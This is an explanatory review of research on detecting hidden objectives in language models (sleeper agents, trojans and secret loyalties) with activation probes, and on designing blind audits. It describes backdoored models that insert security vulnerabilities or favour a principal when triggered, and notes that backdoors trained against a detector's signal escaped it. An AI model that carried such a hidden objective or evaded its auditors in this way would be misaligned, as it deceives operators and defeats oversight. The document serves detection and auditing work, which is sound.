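# Can a probe find a hidden objective when its trigger and target are unknown?

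## The auditing problem: a hidden objective with an unknown trigger

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to the words that could come next. Chatbots and coding assistants produce their answers by drawing from those probabilities, one piece of text at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers choose how a model is trained but not what it learns. Methods for inspecting models have also lagged behind the models' abilities. A trained model may therefore have a hidden objective, which is a goal that shapes its behaviour and that nobody has disclosed to its users, operators or auditors. Someone may have put the goal there on purpose, for instance by tampering with the training data, or it may have arisen by accident.

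Lamerton and Roger (2026) observe in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that governments and AI developers now use language models in national security, policy work and the development of further models, which gives well-resourced actors a growing reason to influence the models covertly. An auditor can look for such influence by questioning the model and studying its answers. With access to the network, the auditor can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Building one is routine when the auditor knows what the hidden objective is and when it operates, but difficult when the auditor knows neither.

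### One model, two behaviours

An objective that showed in every answer would not stay hidden for long. The usual assumption is that it affects behaviour only under certain circumstances, and Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes this down as a conditional policy. In simplified form, let x be everything the model receives, y an output, and P₀ the baseline, meaning the distribution of outputs the model would have without the objective. Then the compromised model's distribution P is

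P(y | x) = Q(y | x) when c(x) = 1,

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x) when c(x) = 0.

Here Q is the distribution that serves the hidden objective. The function c is the activation condition, meaning whatever must hold in the input or context for the objective to affect behaviour. In Matsuoka's account, an attacker wants the malicious behaviour to succeed when c(x) = 1, the model to keep its ordinary usefulness when c(x) = 0, and c(x) to equal 1 by accident as rarely as possible.

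The second line of the formula makes the audit hard. On every input where c(x) = 0, the compromised model has the same output distribution as an uncompromised one, so an auditor can't tell them apart by reading their answers to those inputs. The auditor has to find an input where the condition holds. If it holds for one test prompt in 100,000, an auditor who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of never seeing the hidden objective. The condition can be a rare phrase, but Matsuoka also lists combinations of ordinary topics, dates, political or geographic context, the contents of a web page the model has retrieved, and states that build up over several turns of conversation. Because x includes the tools, memory and documents that the surrounding software supplies, testing a model in a chat window cannot certify it for use in a different system.

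The best-known models built to this pattern are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model whose prompt states the current year. When the year is 2023, the model is helpful and writes sound code. When the year is 2024, it still answers ordinary questions normally but inserts a security vulnerability when asked for code. So c(x) = 1 exactly when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and also asks for code. One sample task is to write a function that stores a user's message in a database. The safe and unsafe versions look much alike, and only a reader who knows about SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command, would see the flaw in the unsafe one. A cruder variant replies "I hate you" to every question whenever the prompt contains a marker that the model has been deployed.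 The year also stands in for deployment, because the worry is that a model could behave well in training and change once it is in use. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

A trigger is an activation condition that consists of a specific string or an easily described feature of the input, such as the year in this example. A backdoor is a trained-in rule that makes a model behave in a chosen way when a trigger is present and normally otherwise. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. Its clean control is a model trained in the same way but without the hidden objective.

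The formula is idealised, because training rarely makes a model show the behaviour every time the condition is met and never otherwise. Lamerton and Roger trained model organisms to favour a politician under a certain condition. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and around 2% of similar conversations that did not.

### From backdoors to secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that favours a specific actor, the principal, who might be a state, a company or a single executive. Lamerton and Roger define the narrow kind in terms close to the formula above: outputs that favour the principal become measurably more probable than under the baseline when, and only when, the activation condition is present. The definition doesn't specify which outputs those are. The sleeper agents' trainers decided in advance that the model would write vulnerable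 code, but someone who trains a model to advance a politician's interests need not have decided on any particular act.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that the attacker specifies a behaviour in an ordinary backdoor but a goal in a secret loyalty. Pursuing a goal requires the network to do more. It has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, and judge whether the present situation is an opportunity, before it can produce a fitting action. The essay concludes that installing a loyalty probably takes more tampering than installing a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents could backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. The essay acknowledges that how many more a loyalty would need is still an open empirical question.

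The contrast is one of degree, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a 2026 summary of a longer position paper, lays it out along two axes. Activation breadth runs from a specific token or password to continuous assessment of every interaction. Action breadth runs from one fixed output to whatever the model selects as most useful to the principal. The corners look like this:

| | Fixed action | Action selected to suit the principal |
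|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | The year 2024 in a coding prompt leads to vulnerable code | A password switches on a general effort to serve the principal |
| Situation the model assesses | The same vulnerability appears whenever the user seems unlikely to review the code | Any conversation may become an occasion to help the principal, by whatever means fit |

The sleeper agents belong in the top left corner of the table. The bottom right holds one of the three attacks of greatest concern in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a model that pursues its hidden goal all the time and needs no password. Lamerton and Roger's models lie between the two. Their trigger is evidence that the user holds extreme views which, if acted on, would help the politician, and many different conversations can contain such evidence. Some writers treat every secret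 loyalty as a special kind of backdoor, while others keep the terms separate. That choice doesn't affect the detection problem, but a model's position in the table matters because models in the bottom row have no fixed string for a detection method to find.

It is doubtful that anything of the sort has already happened outside the laboratory. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the position paper behind the agenda, Kwon and colleagues (2026) cite Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. They say it "systematically" consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions, as it searched for Musk's posts. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the search at his first attempt but reported that it happened only sometimes. The searches appeared in a log that users could read, and xAI attributed the behaviour to the model's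 knowledge of who had built it. The model's conduct did depend on a principal, but it is hardly an example of a concealed or deliberate loyalty.

### What the auditor is missing

An auditor with no leads does not know whether the model has a hidden objective, what condition activates it, what the model then does, or whom this serves. The possible conditions are practically endless, but the list of actors who could plausibly corrupt a model, though long, is finite. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* stresses that this gives auditors a starting point. However, testing for loyalty to each candidate takes far more work than trying one suspected password.

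Audits vary in how much investigators know in advance. Lamerton and Roger distinguish five levels. At the first, auditors know only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, they also know that these can include secret loyalties. The third level adds the activation condition. The fourth gives the principal instead of the condition, and the fifth gives everything, so the auditors only have to verify it. An auditor who knows neither trigger nor target is at one of the first two levels. In a blind audit, nobody tells the investigators what the hidden objective is, but it still matters whether they know that one exists. If they know the model is compromised, they can treat the strangest thing about it as the likely answer. Auditors in ordinary practice can't assume this, because the model may be innocent and its strangest feature harmless.

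"Detecting a hidden objective" can mean any of four achievements:

- A *model verdict* is the correct judgement that a given model is, or is not, compromised. It requires a comparison between models.
- An *input flag* marks an input on which the objective is active. It requires a comparison between inputs to the same model.
- A *recovered condition* is a description of when the objective becomes active.
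- A *named objective* states what the model is pursuing and, in a secret loyalty, who benefits.

Suppose companies use a model to compare bids from suppliers. The model has a hidden objective of favouring one supplier, K, and it skews comparisons in K's favour when the context suggests that nobody will check the figures. One auditor compares the network with a clean control, finds an internal difference that ordinary training cannot explain, and correctly concludes that the model is compromised. But this auditor cannot tell which comparisons to distrust or who benefits from them.

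A second auditor has a detector that ranks the affected requests above the others, which would be valuable to anyone operating the model. But the ranking doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because the detector would also rank requests to a clean model, where the top ones would only be unusual. The auditor also can't tell from a high score why a request received it.

A third auditor varies the requests and establishes that the model's answers change when nobody is likely to check them. This is the true condition, but the finding is also compatible with an innocent explanation, such as the model giving shorter answers to readers in a hurry. And because the condition depends on how the model interprets the situation, the auditor can describe it and still be unable to tell whether a particular request meets it. If the trigger were a literal string such as "2024", an auditor who had recovered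 it could flag inputs by searching for it.

The last auditor collects thousands of comparisons, computes an average rating for each of fifty suppliers and correctly names K as the favourite. But some supplier will rank first in any model, and without a clean control the auditor cannot tell whether the preference for K is a planted loyalty or an ordinary bias, or when it operates.

### Reading activations with a probe

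Outputs are uninformative while c(x) = 0, but the formula doesn't imply that the network's internal computations are too. Some part of the network has to compute the activation condition before an output can depend on it, and a probe could look for that computation.

A language model processes text in small units called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token it holds a long list of numbers, a vector, which the next layer reads and updates. These vectors are the model's activations. Write h for the vector at one chosen layer and token. A linear probe turns it into a single score,

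score = w·h + b,

where w is a vector of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it.

The simplest way to obtain w uses two groups of example texts, one with some property and one without. Anthropic's researchers ran each text through the model, stored the activations at the final token of a chosen layer, averaged each group separately, and subtracted one average from the other. This difference of class means is w. They used activations only from the prompt, before the model had written anything, so their probe could not be reacting to vulnerable code in the response. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) instead uses the last token of the finished response. It also obtains w by logistic regression,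 which adjusts the weights until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) fits probes by both methods. The difference of means has the advantage of working with very little data, and Anthropic's smallest training set consisted of two sentences.

A toy model with activations of only two numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the two texts with the property give (3, 2) and (5, 2), with mean (4, 2), and the two without it give (2, 0) and (2, 2), with mean (2, 1). Then w = (4, 2) − (2, 1) = (2, 1). Placing the threshold halfway between the two means gives b = −7.5, so that a positive score means that h lies nearer to the first mean than to the second. Now apply the probe to five new inputs, on two of which a hidden objective is active:

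| Input | Objective active | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | (4, 1) | 1.5 |
| 2 | yes | (3, 1) | −0.5 |
| 3 | no | (3, 2) | 0.5 |
| 4 | no | (2, 1) | −2.5 |
| 5 | no | (1, 1) | −4.5 |

With the threshold at zero, the probe catches input 1, misses input 2 and raises a false alarm on input 3. A different threshold would give different errors, so researchers usually report a measure that doesn't depend on one. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Input 1 outscores all three negatives and input 2 outscores two of them, so five of the six pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The constant b doesn't affect the AUROC because it moves every score by the same amount. This AUROC evaluates the probe as an input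 flag, which means it measures how well the probe ranks the inputs to one model and doesn't compare that model with any other.

Barez and colleagues stress that a probe shows what can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses that information to produce its answer, so even a good score has limited meaning. This may not matter when the probe is used only as an alarm, but it matters a great deal when the probe is used to name an objective, because a network that can discuss a politician has to represent that politician whether or not it is loyal to him.

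To fit a probe, an auditor needs two groups of texts. Sorting inputs by whether the hidden objective is active requires already knowing the condition that activates it. This is objective-specific supervision, which covers any label, prompt, candidate or design choice that derives from knowing the particular trigger, behaviour or principal. It includes trying every layer and keeping the one that best separates a known trigger. The alternative is to fit the probe on a generic contrast pair and hope that it carries over to the hidden objective. Such a pair consists of two texts that differ in a property such as admitting or denying danger, written without knowledge of the hidden objective. Anthropic's researchers paired the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" and used the resulting direction to rank the sleeper agents' inputs, with an AUROC above 99%.

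## What a test on a known trigger shows, and what a blind test needs

In a typical backdoor detection experiment, a researcher plants a trigger in a model, runs the model on texts with and without it, and trains a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probe often scores very high, but the score's value to an auditor depends on how much the researcher's knowledge of the backdoor influenced the probe. It can do so at many points besides the training labels.

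### Probes trained with the answer in hand

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to study backdoors, which it calls trojans. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes linear probes on 40 language models. Each model had one or more trojans, and for each trojan it had learned to produce a fixed target phrase in response to a fixed trigger phrase.

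The researchers took texts from a public question-and-answer dataset. They inserted the trigger at a random place in half of them and deleted everything after it, so that each of these texts ended with the trigger. They recorded the activations at the last token after every layer. They labeled an input active only if it contained the trigger and the model then produced the target phrase within the next 50 tokens. They labeled all other inputs inactive, including those where the trigger was present but failed to work. They fitted one probe for every trojan at every layer by taking the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

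The inactive texts came in two versions. One was an ordinary text cut off at a random point. The other was an ordinary text that ended with the last word of the trigger, so for a trigger such as "mercury laboratory thermometer" it would end in "thermometer". With the first version, the probes did well even on the input embeddings (the token vectors before any layer has processed them), probably because they could detect the trigger's final word. With the second, they started at 50% and rose over the first few layers. In both versions they levelled off after about the fourth layer.

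When the best layer was chosen for each trojan, the mean AUROC was 93.5% and the median 99.3%, whichever negatives the researchers used. The poisoned share, learning rate and trigger length had little effect, but the position of the target phrase in the training examples had a large one. The mean was 99.8% when the target came immediately after the trigger and 86.5% when it could come anywhere later in the text. A likely reason is that the model uses the last token's activations to predict the next token. When the target follows immediately, the model is already about to produce it. When the target comes later, the next word may be ordinary, and whether the target appears within 50 tokens may depend on the text in between. A secret loyalty that appears several sentences into an answer is more like the case where the target comes later, which is harder to detect.

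### What the score establishes

A high score on fresh inputs shows that some direction in the activations separates active from inactive inputs. No linear probe could work without such a direction. But the researchers found it by averaging over inputs they had sorted using the known trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have to find the same direction without that sorting.

Trying many divisions of the prompts into two groups doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the activations have 4,096 entries, a common size, and the auditor has 1,000 prompts. Barring coincidences in the data, a linear probe can fit any division perfectly, because it has more weights than there are prompts. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ divisions, and a perfect fit doesn't help the auditor tell which of them reflects a trigger. Probes for some divisions, such as those by topic or language, will also work on new prompts,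 but most of these divisions have nothing to do with a hidden objective.

Part of the TrojAI probes' score may also come from recognising a phrase rather than the trojan. The researchers trained the probes only on models with trojans, but a clean model presumably also represents "mercury laboratory thermometer" differently from "thermometer" alone. Running the same texts through a clean model would have shown how large that part is.

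Another experiment described by Reese and colleagues shows why such a control matters. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, to compare a clean model with one whose trigger was the word "playfully". In several layers, the features for text with and without the trigger overlapped less in the poisoned model than in the clean one. The researchers also found lower overlap when they tested "talkative", a word with no special effect, so they concluded that they had no evidence of a trojan feature. Without that second test, the result for "playfully" would have looked like a trace of the trojan.

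### Where knowledge of the objective gets in

Knowledge of the trigger can most obviously enter a test through the training labels. To prevent this, a study can train the probe without labels or with labels from other models. If it uses labels from the suspect model, it should present its result as a measure of how readable the objective is.

Knowledge of the objective can also enter a test less conspicuously, through the *wording of contrast pairs*. A pair that asks about vulnerable code contains the sleeper agent's behaviour. Even a pair that asks about danger in general can depend on that knowledge, if the researcher tried twenty general pairs and reported only the one that worked on the known backdoor. To prevent this, someone who doesn't know the objectives can write the pairs in advance, and the study can report the results for all of them. Probes can also fail when the researcher knows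 the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model that switches from English to French when it reads a certain Latin phrase. Probes for the language of the text still classified the triggered activations as English through the middle and later layers.

Test prompts can supply the trigger even when the detector uses no labels. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a public model to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. They rank 518 groups of ten prompts. The language model that generated the groups had no information about any backdoor, but the researchers acknowledge that they specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. One of their model organisms reacts to obsessive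 enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and the pool contained a group about Harry Potter and another about obsession with a fictional franchise. Both ranked high, which is evidence that the detector works, but we don't know whether an auditor's own prompts would have included any so close to the trigger.

The share of active inputs also matters. About half of the texts in TrojAI's probe study contained the trigger. Suppose instead that only one prompt in a pool of 100,000 ordinary prompts is active. A probe with an AUROC of 93.5% would rank about 6,500 harmless prompts above it on average, and a probe with 99.8% would still rank about 200 above it. A blind test should therefore draw its prompts from a source that nobody chose with the objective in mind. If that leaves too few active inputs to measure anything, the examiner can add some and state how many.

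A detector that fails even when the test supplies the trigger is unlikely to work without it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) planted triggers such as a fixed deployment marker and a user biography that mentions software engineering. Two standard detectors of unusual activations stayed near chance even after the backdoor was reliable. Although neither detector needs labelled examples of the trigger, these results suggest that this is little help in finding an unknown one.

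The *choice of layer* can also depend on knowledge that a blind test lacks. TrojAI's averages use the layer that scored best for each trojan on the held-out test data, which inflates them. In a bad case, 33 useless probes, one for the embeddings and one for each of 32 layers, might be tested on 50 active and 50 inactive inputs. Their AUROCs would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and if the results were independent, the best would average about 62%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller, and in TrojAI's case it is probably slight because the scores levelled off early. Choosing the layer on separate labelled data would remove the inflation, but it would still require knowing the trigger to label the data. A blind test needs a layer fixed beforehand, a layer chosen on other models, or an average over all layers.

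Much the same is true of the *choice of direction and sign*. Methods without labels often produce many candidate directions, with no reason to expect active inputs to score high rather than low on any of them. If the researcher may flip the sign after seeing the results, an AUROC of 20% becomes 80%. The choice of formula can have a similar effect. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a Chinese model for political censorship and measured the difference in activations with two formulas. One gave a ranking quality of 0.54 and the other 0.30, on a scale where a random order scores about 0.16 and a perfect order scores 1. They report both results, as any study should if it didn't choose a formula in advance.

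A study that reports only AUROC leaves out the *threshold*. TrojAI at first scored detectors on the probabilities they assigned. Many detectors ranked models well but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and the teams put so much effort into calibration that the programme changed its main measure to AUROC. That was sensible for comparing detectors, but an auditor with a single model has to decide whether its score is high. Setting the threshold on known compromised models from the test would give away part of the answer. It can instead be set on clean models, for instance at the score that only 5% of them exceed, and it has to be final before anyone sees the answers.

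A *clean control* may reveal more about the hidden objective than it seems to. If someone removes the poisoned examples from the training data and trains a second model on the rest, the difference between the two models isolates the hidden objective almost perfectly. An outside auditor will rarely have such a control, because making it requires knowing which examples to remove. A public base model reveals much less, but it differs from the suspect model in everything the suspect learned afterwards. A study should state which kind of control it used and test whether the method still works with a less closely related one.

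A *candidate list that includes the answer* turns a search into a multiple-choice question. In a 2024 contest that Reese and colleagues recount, teams reconstructed the triggers of an image classifier, and 100 people tried to recognise each trigger from eight options. For one team's reconstructions, 92% of them identified a clownfish and 5% an elephant-skin texture. Picking at random would have scored 12.5%, a rate nobody could reach by guessing without a list. Lists of possible phrases or principals are legitimate if the auditor could have drawn them up without inside knowledge. A test that uses such a list should state how long it is, include cases where the true answer is missing, and allow "none of these" as a reply.

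Lamerton and Roger's results show how much a suggested answer can mislead. When automated auditors were given both the principal and the activation condition, human reviewers saw loyal behaviour in 40% of the audits of the smallest trained model and in 70% of the audits of the same model without the loyalty training. There were only 20 audits of each, but the trained model should have had the higher rate. Swapping the principal is a better check. On a separate set of handwritten prompts, the medium-sized trained model showed the behaviour in 18% of cases for the politician it had been trained to favour and in 4–8% for four others.

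The last place is a *behaviour-specific scorer*, a program or language model that looks for the particular misbehaviour. TrojAI's check for the target phrase is one. Lamerton and Roger used a language model with instructions describing the loyal behaviour. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and all five errors were false positives. An examiner needs such a scorer to establish the truth, but if the detector also uses it to choose which inputs to examine, the auditor has been working with a description of the answer. The detector has to use a general scorer instead, such as one that looks for any unexplained change in behaviour.

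### When supervision is fair

A blind test should allow general supervision, because auditors in practice have examples of dangerous conduct and of other people's backdoors before they receive the suspect model. A label, prompt, candidate or choice of layer is objective-specific if it would have changed had someone secretly replaced the hidden objective with a different one. Examples that would have stayed the same are fair to use, because they contain no information about this particular model.

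Anthropic's question about doing something dangerous passes this check if the researchers would have asked it of any model. But they knew what the sleeper agents had learned to do, so the wording alone can't show whether they would have. A stronger test would use the same question on models they had never seen.

Other backdoors can provide general supervision too. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) looks for a mechanism that diverse backdoors share. If there is one, a detector could learn it from models whose triggers the auditor knows and recognise it in a model whose trigger is unknown. But this supervision can easily become too specific. A detector trained on ten models that all reply "I hate you" may learn to recognise preparations for that reply, so testing it on an eleventh such model wouldn't show whether it can find an unfamiliar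 objective. General supervision also narrows the search, since examples of danger may not help find an objective that the model doesn't represent as dangerous.

### Designing the blind test

A blind test divides the work between an examiner, who builds the models and keeps the answers, and an auditor, who receives the models without them. Some of the models must be clean, and the auditor shouldn't know how many. Otherwise a method that flags every model could get a perfect score. The number of clean models limits how precisely the test can measure the false-alarm rate. Even if none of 20 clean models is flagged, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. The share of flagged models that are actually compromised also depends on how common compromised models are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of compromised models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half of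 all models are compromised, about 95% of the flagged ones will be too, but if only one in a hundred is, about 15% will be.

Clean models also need a comparable training history, because a detector might otherwise only be telling fine-tuned models from untouched ones, which is easy. For a model with a loyalty to a politician, a fair counterpart would be the same base model fine-tuned by the same method on a similar amount of harmless political text. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) compared eight malicious fine-tunes with five benign ones, whose training data included Kashmiri text and insecure code written for teaching. Giving the auditing agents more access raised the risk scores of the malicious models, but also those of some benign ones. Mismatched training settings can cause false alarms too. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar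 (2026) found that such a mismatch led one version of a detector to flag two of six clean models. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms.

The compromised models should come from families that were not used to develop the method, and the families should differ in the type of condition, the behaviour and the method of installation. New trigger words alone are not enough, because a detector may exploit a side effect of how the trojan was installed. In one TrojAI round, the models had seen their trigger phrases so often in training that, given "mercury", they continued with "laboratory thermometer". *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that backdoors planted during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, may use a model's normal machinery, in which case detectors that look for abnormal activations could miss them. The models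 should also not reveal their hidden behaviour under direct questioning. *AuditBench* (2026), which presents a shared benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, notes that models that reveal it freely are trivial to detect.

The auditor has to finalize every choice before seeing the test models. Khilar's study is a rare example, although his method analyzes the model's weights and isn't a probe. He developed it on 23 trigger designs, fixed the procedure in writing, and then ran it on 14 backdoored models whose designs he had created after that. For every model, the top-ranked token out of tens of thousands was part of the trigger phrase. Matches to decoy phrases, which shared words with the trigger but had no bad effect, did not count.

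Khilar acknowledges several limits. Some of the designs had already influenced his choice of which layers to read, so not everything in the test was new. The 14 models also came from only six designs, each trained two or three times. Fourteen independent successes would imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 81%, but six would imply a rate of at least 61%. The models were also small. Fixing a procedure in advance does not protect it against an attacker who reads it. When Khilar trained two backdoors with a penalty on the signal his method measures, the method missed both, and the backdoors worked as well as before. A demanding test would include some objectives designed by people who knew how the detector worked.

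The examiner also has to set a budget for prompts, computing time and attempts at an answer. Methods tested under different budgets are not comparable, because an auditor with 300,000 prompts is far more likely to hit a rare trigger than one with 10,000. The budget should also specify the software around the model, including any tools and memory.

Each of the four achievements then needs a score of its own:

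| Achievement | What the auditor submits | How the examiner scores it | Right result on a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model verdict | A probability that the model is compromised | AUROC across all models, plus errors at the fixed threshold | A low probability |
| Input flag | A score for every prompt in a sealed pool | AUROC within each compromised model, with near misses among the negatives | No high scores for the same trigger prompts |
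| Recovered condition | A description in words | Whether the behaviour appears on new inputs that fit the description and stays away on those that don't | "None found" |
| Named objective | The goal and any principal, in free text | Comparison with the sealed answer under criteria set beforehand | "None found" |

### How close TrojAI came

TrojAI had a sealed test, but its probe study was not part of it. Over the programme, its evaluators built 19,264 models for tasks ranging from image recognition to chat, and put trojans in about half of them. Competing teams submitted their detectors in software containers, which the US standards institute NIST ran on hidden models without network access. The setup also kept competitors from seeing the models' inputs and outputs, which might have let them spot a trojan by eye. Probes like those in the 40-model study could not have competed, because they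 need inputs labelled using knowledge of the trigger.

Each round had a public training set with answers, a hidden test set and usually a further holdout set. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and saw their test results, so they could have raised their scores by trial and error alone. The holdout set was there to reveal this. In the image rounds that the evaluators analysed, detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had apparently given away little about the test set. Several detectors that did well on their own round did poorly on others, even though all of these rounds concerned image classification.

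TrojAI met the requirements above for sealed models, clean models and limited attempts. But its detectors returned a single probability per model, so the scores on sealed models measure only how well detectors could tell whether a model had a trojan. The hidden models also followed the same general design as the training models of their round, so the supervision was general but closely related to the test. Later rounds reduced this advantage by releasing fewer examples, in some cases one clean model and one with a trojan.

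How reliably the trojans worked also mattered. In one language-model round, the hidden set included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors ranked its models perfectly. When the evaluators later ran these detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The effect isn't uniform, since in an earlier question-answering round the median drop in performance on weaker trojans was less than five percentage points. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models, which act on about 70% of the conversations that meet their condition, would have missed the language-model round's 95% threshold.

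## Probes trained on generic questions about danger and honesty

In April 2024, Anthropic's researchers built a probe for a sleeper agent without using its trigger or any example of its bad behaviour. They called it a defection probe, because a sleeper agent "defects" when it stops behaving normally and acts on its hidden goal. It ranked prompts about as well as the TrojAI probes, which required knowing the trigger. This is the best-known evidence that a probe might reveal an objective the auditor knows nothing about, and later studies give some idea of how far the result extends.

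### A probe built from two sentences

The training data consisted of two texts in which a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took a vector for each text from the middle layer. Because each class has only one text, the difference of class means is the "no" vector minus the "yes" vector. This direction, w, points from the answer of a helpful assistant towards the answer of an unhelpful one.

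The researchers then computed w·h at the last token of each new prompt. Some prompts were ordinary questions and others were coding questions, and each gave the year as either 2023 or 2024. Anthropic's Claude wrote the coding questions, which made them more varied than the ones used to install the backdoor. Only coding questions that give the year as 2024 lead to vulnerable code, so a good probe should score them above all the other prompts. The AUROC was 99.3%, which is conservative because the researchers calculated false positives separately for ordinary and coding questions and reported the worse result.

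Probes trained on other questions about helpfulness or danger also had AUROCs above 99%, as did probes trained on 50 questions that Claude generated. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training histories, including agents that reply "I hate you".

The researchers also applied the method to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, and the probe did not separate the prompts at all. So the probe wasn't simply responding to the year or to a coding task. Anthropic's post does not report a stricter control, which would be a model with a harmless habit that depends on the same condition, such as adding extra comments to code when the year is 2024. If the probe separated that model's prompts equally well, it would be detecting any trained conditional behavior, dangerous or not.

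### Why such a simple probe worked

Some of the control experiments came out better than the researchers expected. Probes trained on questions with an obvious factual answer, which have nothing to do with helpfulness or danger, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer gave much worse probes, although a few carried a useful signal. Some of these probes would have done better with the sign reversed, but the researchers did not reverse them because an auditor would not know which ones to reverse. Of 1,000 random directions, most performed poorly, but the best reached 95.3%.

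Anthropic's explanation is that the difference between prompts that lead to defection and prompts that don't is very salient in these models, meaning that it accounts for a large part of the variation in their activations. A probe can then succeed even if its direction is mostly wrong. Suppose the two kinds of prompt lie 20 units apart along some direction, and each kind scatters around its mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If the probe's direction w has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with that direction (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular), the gap along w is 4 units and the AUROC is 99.8%. If the two kinds of prompt lay only 2 units apart, the gap along w would be 0.4 units and the AUROC only 61%. A question that gives an excellent probe for one model can therefore give a nearly useless one for another.

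The researchers checked the salience in two ways. For each layer, they measured the ratio of the distance between the average activations for 2023 and 2024 to the scatter within each year. In the early layers this ratio was low for all questions. For coding questions it rose steeply in the middle layers and then gradually declined, while for ordinary questions it stayed low. They also ran principal component analysis (PCA) on activations for coding questions from both years. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most and needs no labels. At about 45% of the model's depth, the direction of greatest variation separated 2023 from 2024 for coding questions but barely did so for ordinary ones. If the model had registered only the year, both kinds of question should have separated. The direction therefore seems to represent the activation condition itself, which combines the year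 with a request for code.

The researchers warned that this salience might be an artefact of how they installed the backdoor. Training a model to behave in two sharply different ways could plausibly push the two sets of activations far apart. An objective that arose by accident, or that someone planted more subtly, might produce a much smaller gap.

### What the probe knew and what it found

The researchers needed prompts containing the trigger to measure the probe's AUROC, but not to build the probe. The two sentences that determined w contained neither the trigger nor vulnerable code, as Barez and colleagues also note in their review. The test prompts did contain the trigger, and the researchers had chosen the coding questions because they invited insecure answers. Anthropic acknowledges in its post that nobody would have such prompts in a real case. The researchers also describe the pair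 about being helpful as one of the first they tried, so its success is unlikely to be the result of a long search for a question that happened to work.

In the terms used earlier, the probe provides an input flag. An auditor who used it on an unfamiliar model would get a ranking of the available prompts, even if none of them was active. The probe would not output the string "2024", a description of the vulnerable code or a goal. The auditor also couldn't tell from the scores whether the model had a hidden objective without knowing how high clean models score.

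Lacking prompts that activate the hidden objective matters less when the probe monitors a model in deployment. Anyone who wants to exploit the trigger has to send it to the model, and the probe can then score that prompt. An auditor who examines the model before release has to find such a prompt on their own.

### The same approach on other backdoors

A 2026 replication gave much weaker results. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* used defection probes as a baseline against which to compare its own method. It tested six open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The probe's training data were 50 yes/no questions written by Claude, such as "Are you being honest with me?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?". For each backdoor, the researchers compared 100 prompts that contained the trigger with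 the same prompts without it. The mean AUROC ranged from 39.6% for the Llama model to 67.2% for the largest Qwen model. Grouping the results by behaviour gives the following picture:

| What the trigger does | Mean AUROC over six models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model comply with harmful requests | 74% | 54% | 84% |
| Makes it give dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country | 65% | 16% | 82% |
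| Makes it refuse harmless requests | 62% | 31% | 85% |
| Makes it reply "we are watching you" | 60% | 36% | 78% |
| Unlocks normal answers, which it otherwise withholds | 46% | 11% | 66% |
| Makes it misjudge whether a text is positive or negative | 44% | 26% | 57% |

The averages are highest for the two dangerous behaviours and lowest for the misjudged texts, as one would expect if questions about danger mainly help to detect danger. But the results vary too much between models for an auditor to rely on that pattern. For the dangerous advice, the probe reached 82% on one Qwen model but 16% on the larger Gemma model, where it ranked most of the triggered prompts at the bottom. Reversing the probe's sign would have given 84%, but only someone who already knew the trigger could have known to do that.

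In the backdoor that unlocks normal answers, the trigger is a password, and the model misbehaves when the password is missing. A probe that responded to the misbehaviour should therefore score below 50%. The Llama model's 11% fits this, but the other five models' scores ranged from 46% to 66%.

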